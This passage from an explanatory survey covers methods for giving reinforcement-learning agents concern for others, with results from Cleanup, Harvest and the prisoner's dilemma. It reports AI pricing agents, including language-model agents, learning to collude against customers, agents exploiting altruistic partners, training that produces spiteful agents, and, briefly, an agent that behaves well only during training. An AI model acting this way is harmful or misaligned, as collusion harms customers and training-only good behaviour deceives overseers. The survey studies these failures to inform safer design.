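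The penalty for being behind, likened to envy, worked best in Harvest. A single envious agent made harvesting sustainable by fining those who took too much. But the group lost huge amounts to fines. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining an agent for eating apples does not directly make cleaning more attractive.

These preferences also seem to help agents learn about the future. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality, the benefit disappeared. Normally, an agent that takes too much receives a penalty immediately, long before the apples run out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from an early warning of long-term consequences, not only from weaker selfishness.

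#### How much to leave for others

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person prefers to divide rewards between herself and others. Expressed as an angle, 0° means an agent prefers to have all the reward, 45° means it prefers equal shares, and 90° means it prefers the others to have everything. Each agent's reward is its own payoff minus a penalty proportional to the difference between its preferred angle and the angle of the actual division.

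They trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. In some populations every agent had the same angle, while in others the angles varied around an average. The table gives some of the average group returns. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples.

| Population | Average angle | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0° | 588 | −10 |
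| Identical | 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Identical | 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Varied | 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Varied | 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Agents that preferred equal shares earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The angle measures only how the agents divide the reward, so they could come close to their preferred division even when everyone earned equally little.

McKee and colleagues argue that diversity makes agents more adaptable. The varied population with an average of 75° did best in Cleanup, but the table has no population of identical agents at 75° to compare it with. At 45°, where the two can be compared, the differences were small relative to the variation between populations. Among the identical altruists, most of the rewards unexpectedly went to a small share of the population.

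#### Combining altruism and fairness

An agent that maximises only the total reward gives no weight to how it is divided. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that waits at a crossroads indefinitely because this reduces the average journey time. In the paper's experiments, fully social agents sometimes concentrated all the rewards in one agent. Agents with some selfishness did not make such sacrifices, and in some cases they were more efficient as well as fairer.

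Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, dealt with this by combining altruism and fairness in one formula. For two players it is

U = [s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other's^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where s is the weight on the agent's own payoff and ρ determines how much it dislikes inequality. At ρ = 1 it cares only about the weighted sum, and lower values make it care more about equality. The next table applies the formula to the running game with s = 0.3. The last column uses ρ = 0.2, as Wei and colleagues did in Cleanup.

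| Outcome | Altruism alone, ρ = 1 | Altruism and fairness, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 15 | 15 |
| Only she cooperates | 17.5 | 4.2 |
| Only she defects | 7.5 | 0.06 |
| Both defect | 10 | 10 |

The altruist cooperates even with a defector, while adding fairness makes her a conditional cooperator.

Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in Cleanup, including a harder version in which half of all attempts to clean failed. In the harder version, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs with the combined preference, two with inequity aversion, and none when agents maximised either their own reward or the pair's average. Pairs with the combined preference also earned more than twice as much as pairs with inequity aversion. In the normal version, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the combined preference and three with inequity aversion.

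These agents considered expected future rewards, while the inequity-averse ones compared past rewards, so combining the two preferences may not fully explain the better results. The agents also tended not to punish free riders, which could be a weakness in a group with selfish members.

#### Concern without seeing other agents' rewards

Most of these methods require each agent to know what rewards the others receive. Outside a simulation, a delivery robot can see what another company's robot does but not the reward its developer programmed. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, therefore had each agent learn to predict its own reward. The agent then applied this prediction to what happened to others to estimate what it would have received in their place.

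In the simplest test, the Escape Room, an agent loses 1 for pulling a lever. If at least half the agents pull it at once, a door opens and every agent at the door earns 10. With five agents, three must pull the lever so that two can leave, which gives the group a total of 17. Agents rewarded only for their own payoffs never learned to pull it and earned nothing. The best agents that could see others' rewards reached 17, and so did the best agents that estimated those rewards.

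In Cleanup, estimated rewards sometimes worked better than true rewards. In groups of five, agents that saw the true rewards and valued the others' average reward collected the most apples, 1,530. But the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents using estimates collected about 12% fewer apples but divided the apples and the work almost equally. They also used a look-ahead that credited an agent with the future value of its position. Without this, an agent cleaning the river would have looked poor just when it was about to benefit from new apples.

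The estimates were less reliable in Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with seven agents. The best agents using estimates earned twice as much as selfish learners, but less than the best agents with true rewards. In a further test where each agent saw only a small area around itself, the look-ahead caused cooperation between inequity-averse agents to collapse, because they reacted to reward gaps that did not exist.

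Mohamed and colleagues still gave each agent the observations and actions of all the others during training. Competing companies may be unwilling to share even this information. The method also works most directly when all agents value the same things. When two of five agents valued apples twice as much as the others, the best agents using estimates still shared more evenly than those using true rewards. However, no group gave more apples to the agents who valued them more.

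### Concern that also benefits the learner

The two approaches can overlap, because concern for others can raise an agent's own long-run payoff. McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learners with "fairness-mediated team learning". A player using this rule tries to reduce the gap between the two players' payoffs when the gap is large, and to raise their total payoff when the gap is small.

A player who cares about both the total payoff and fairness can help a pair escape from mutual defection. At first, the payoffs are equal and low, so she tries to raise the total by cooperating occasionally. If her partner exploits her, she gives more priority to fairness and cooperates less readily. She gradually learns to reward his cooperation and to stop cooperating after he defects. Even a selfish partner then earns more by cooperating, and learns to do so. Most pairs with at least one such player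 ended up cooperating.

The rule needs to include both the total payoff and fairness. A player who cared only about the total tended to cooperate unconditionally while her selfish partner defected. A player who cared only about fairness achieved equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, and rules that earned more became more common. Selfish learning won if learners had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies. After about 60 chances, the fair rule did better whatever rule the partner used, and in simulations with longer learning, the fair rule spread from one player in 1,000 to almost everyone. Selfish learning could survive in some games where selfish pairs reached an efficient outcome, even if they divided the payoffs unfairly. The selfish learners in these simulations did not try to shape their partners' learning, so the result does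 not show that the fair rule would beat LOLA.

To see whether people learn in a similar way, McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, in which students played against generous and extortionate programs. They argue that the students' resistance to extortion fits learning that values fairness. But the earlier calculation showed that copying the program's last move could explain much of that resistance.

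#### Caring in proportion to trust

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, let an agent's concern vary with what it believes about its partner. With two players, the utility of their Bayesian Reciprocator is

U = own payoff + B × partner's payoff,

where B is the probability it gives to the partner also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. The weight w is therefore a belief that changes with experience. In the running game, the agent cooperates if B is above 2/3.

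Suppose a player thinks there is a 70% chance that her partner is a reciprocator, a 15% chance that he is selfish, and a 15% chance that he is an altruist who always wants to cooperate. If 5% of moves are mistakes and a reciprocator would begin by cooperating, her beliefs after his first move are as follows.

| Type of partner | Before | After he cooperates | After he defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 70% | 82% | 19% |
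| Altruist | 15% | 17% | 4% |
| Selfish | 15% | 1% | 77% |

If he cooperates, she continues to cooperate. If he defects, her concern for him falls from 0.70 to 0.19, and she defects too. She learns less from a second defection, because a reciprocator would also defect against a partner he no longer trusted. To make such inferences, each agent tracks what everyone who saw the same events should believe.

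The agent chooses the best move for the current interaction without planning ahead, so its cooperation is intrinsic and would continue in a known last round with a partner it trusted. But cooperation also depends on the starting value of the agent's belief, B, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set at 0.5. That would be too low for cooperation in the running game. In their main simulations, however, the average benefit of helping was five times the cost, so a belief above 0.2 would be enough in a typical interaction.

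Those simulations used populations of ten agents, and successful types became more common. Selfish agents won when each pair interacted fewer than three times, but reciprocators were the most common type when pairs interacted three or more times. With nine interactions, reciprocators did best as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes. They also did well when agents met only once, if enough others could watch. In these one-time meetings, misperceptions were more damaging than mistakes. Selfish agents won once observers misperceived at least 7.5% of actions, because agents then formed different beliefs while assuming they had all seen the same thing.

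In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that the reciprocator beat established strategies, including tit-for-tat, in most of the conditions they tested. But the selfish agents valued only their immediate payoffs, so they never built a reputation. A more patient selfish agent could imitate a reciprocator until the last round and then defect. The formula also gives no weight to a partner the agent is sure is an unconditional altruist, so the reciprocator would exploit that partner, although the altruist had done nothing wrong.

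### When self-interested cooperation breaks down

Agents that cooperate out of self-interest will stop if the match becomes too short. A developer who trains them on the running game at δ = 0.8 and uses them at δ = 0.6, which is below the selfish threshold, should expect them to defect once they adapt.

They also need to be able to detect defection. Suppose a player's partner follows grim trigger, but notices each defection only with probability q and otherwise believes she cooperated. Defecting still gains her 10 immediately, but it ends their cooperation only if he notices. Cooperating is then worthwhile if

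δ ≥ 2/(2 + q).

If a player notices only half of the other's defections, the threshold for cooperation rises from 0.67 to 0.8, and if he notices only a quarter, it rises to about 0.89. Better monitoring can therefore make cooperation possible without changing what either player cares about.

#### Cooperation against customers

Self-interested players can also cooperate at other people's expense. Suppose the two players are competing sellers, and "cooperating" means keeping prices high. They earn 15 each instead of 10, but their customers pay more. If one seller cuts prices and takes business from the other, the other cuts prices too. Continued contact, good monitoring and a credible threat of retaliation then help sustain an agreement that harms customers.

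Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that algorithms can learn to collude without communicating. They had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, each rewarded only for its own profit. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it by lowering its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents based on language models also set prices above the competitive level, and that seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went.

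Giving the sellers concern for each other would make the problem worse. With w = 0.2, the threshold for keeping prices high falls from 0.67 to 0.54. Concern for customers helps only if it is strong enough. If high prices cost customers 12 per round in total, and each seller gives the other seller's payoff and the customers' payoff the same weight, the sellers still prefer both charging high prices to both charging low ones unless that weight exceeds 0.71.

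Removing the conditions that sustain useful cooperation, such as the ability to detect defection, can also prevent collusion. At δ = 0.8, collusion between selfish sellers breaks down if each notices fewer than half of the other's price cuts, so secret discounts can protect customers.

### When built-in concern goes wrong

Agents that care about others can keep cooperating in a last round or when nobody is watching, but selfish agents may exploit them. Hughes and colleagues call their guilt-prone agents "quite exploitable". In the game Cleanup, guilt worked only when a large proportion of the group had it, and a developer can't ensure that if other companies supply some of the agents.

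Giving concern for others the wrong weight can do as much damage as leaving it out. In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues found that agents with true rewards and a strong aversion to being ahead stopped eating apples altogether. In Commons Harvest, inequity-averse agents with true rewards almost stopped harvesting or fined one another, and the group finished with an average of −1,935. Too much altruism can also be harmful. When Wei and colleagues made agents almost indifferent to their own rewards, rewards and work were shared much less equally.

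The best weight also depends on the game. McKee and colleagues tried several penalty weights and chose 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup. Mohamed and colleagues tuned their weights separately for each game and group size. A developer can't tune the weight in advance for unfamiliar situations, so a value that worked in training may be wrong later.

### Keeping spite out of training

Training can also produce agents that put a negative weight on others' payoffs. To make this less likely, Macé and colleagues suggest that developers could reward agents for benefiting others, search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour in those situations, and select agents by their own scores instead of their rank against other agents.

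Developers could also replace some zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills without rewarding harm. Macé and colleagues would also remove games in which an agent gains by making others back down, because a reputation for spite is useful in such games. Where agents learn by imitating people, developers could ask them not to retaliate out of spite and filter spiteful examples from the data.

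These changes must still leave agents able to punish defection, so penalizing every harmful move would go too far. Macé and colleagues also want evidence that their proposals would not make systems much less capable, since developers might otherwise reject the proposals.

Less spiteful agents also risk getting worse deals, since spite can discourage a rival from demanding too much. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be relatively small, because rivals may not know how the agent was trained or may already have committed to a policy. Overall, they consider reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm.

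They are less sure that developers can control what an agent ends up wanting. They think reducing spite would matter most if developers failed to give a system the goals they intended. But that failure would also be a reason to doubt that changes in training had reduced spite as intended. If an agent's early tendencies shape its final goals, developers would have to predict which tendencies a training method produces and how they later combine. If early tendencies don't matter, the reward could still matter, but only if the agent came to value something close to what the developers rewarded. Either approach could fail if the agent had learned to behave well only during training.

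### Matching the approach to the conditions

The best choice depends on who the other agents are, how long they will interact and who else their cooperation affects.

| Conditions of use | Approach favoured | Main reason or precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Long matches, and partners who can see and respond to defection | Self-interest, with opponent shaping during training | Cooperation pays, but shaping may lead to extortion |
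| Known endings or actions that nobody can check | Concern for others | Self-interest gives no reason to cooperate |
| One developer trains every agent | Concern for others, combining altruism and fairness | Altruism alone may leave some agents with all the costs |
| Unfamiliar partners, some of them selfish | Conditional concern, such as the Bayesian Reciprocator's | It limits exploitation, but needs several meetings or reliable reports |
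| Other agents' rewards are hidden, but their situations and actions are visible | Concern based on estimated rewards | Estimates are less useful when agents value different things |
| Payoffs or group size will change after training | Neither without further testing | Both the selfish threshold and the best weight may change |
| Cooperation would harm customers or other outsiders | Self-interest without training that encourages cooperation, or concern that includes the outsiders | Independent learners may still collude, so prices need monitoring |
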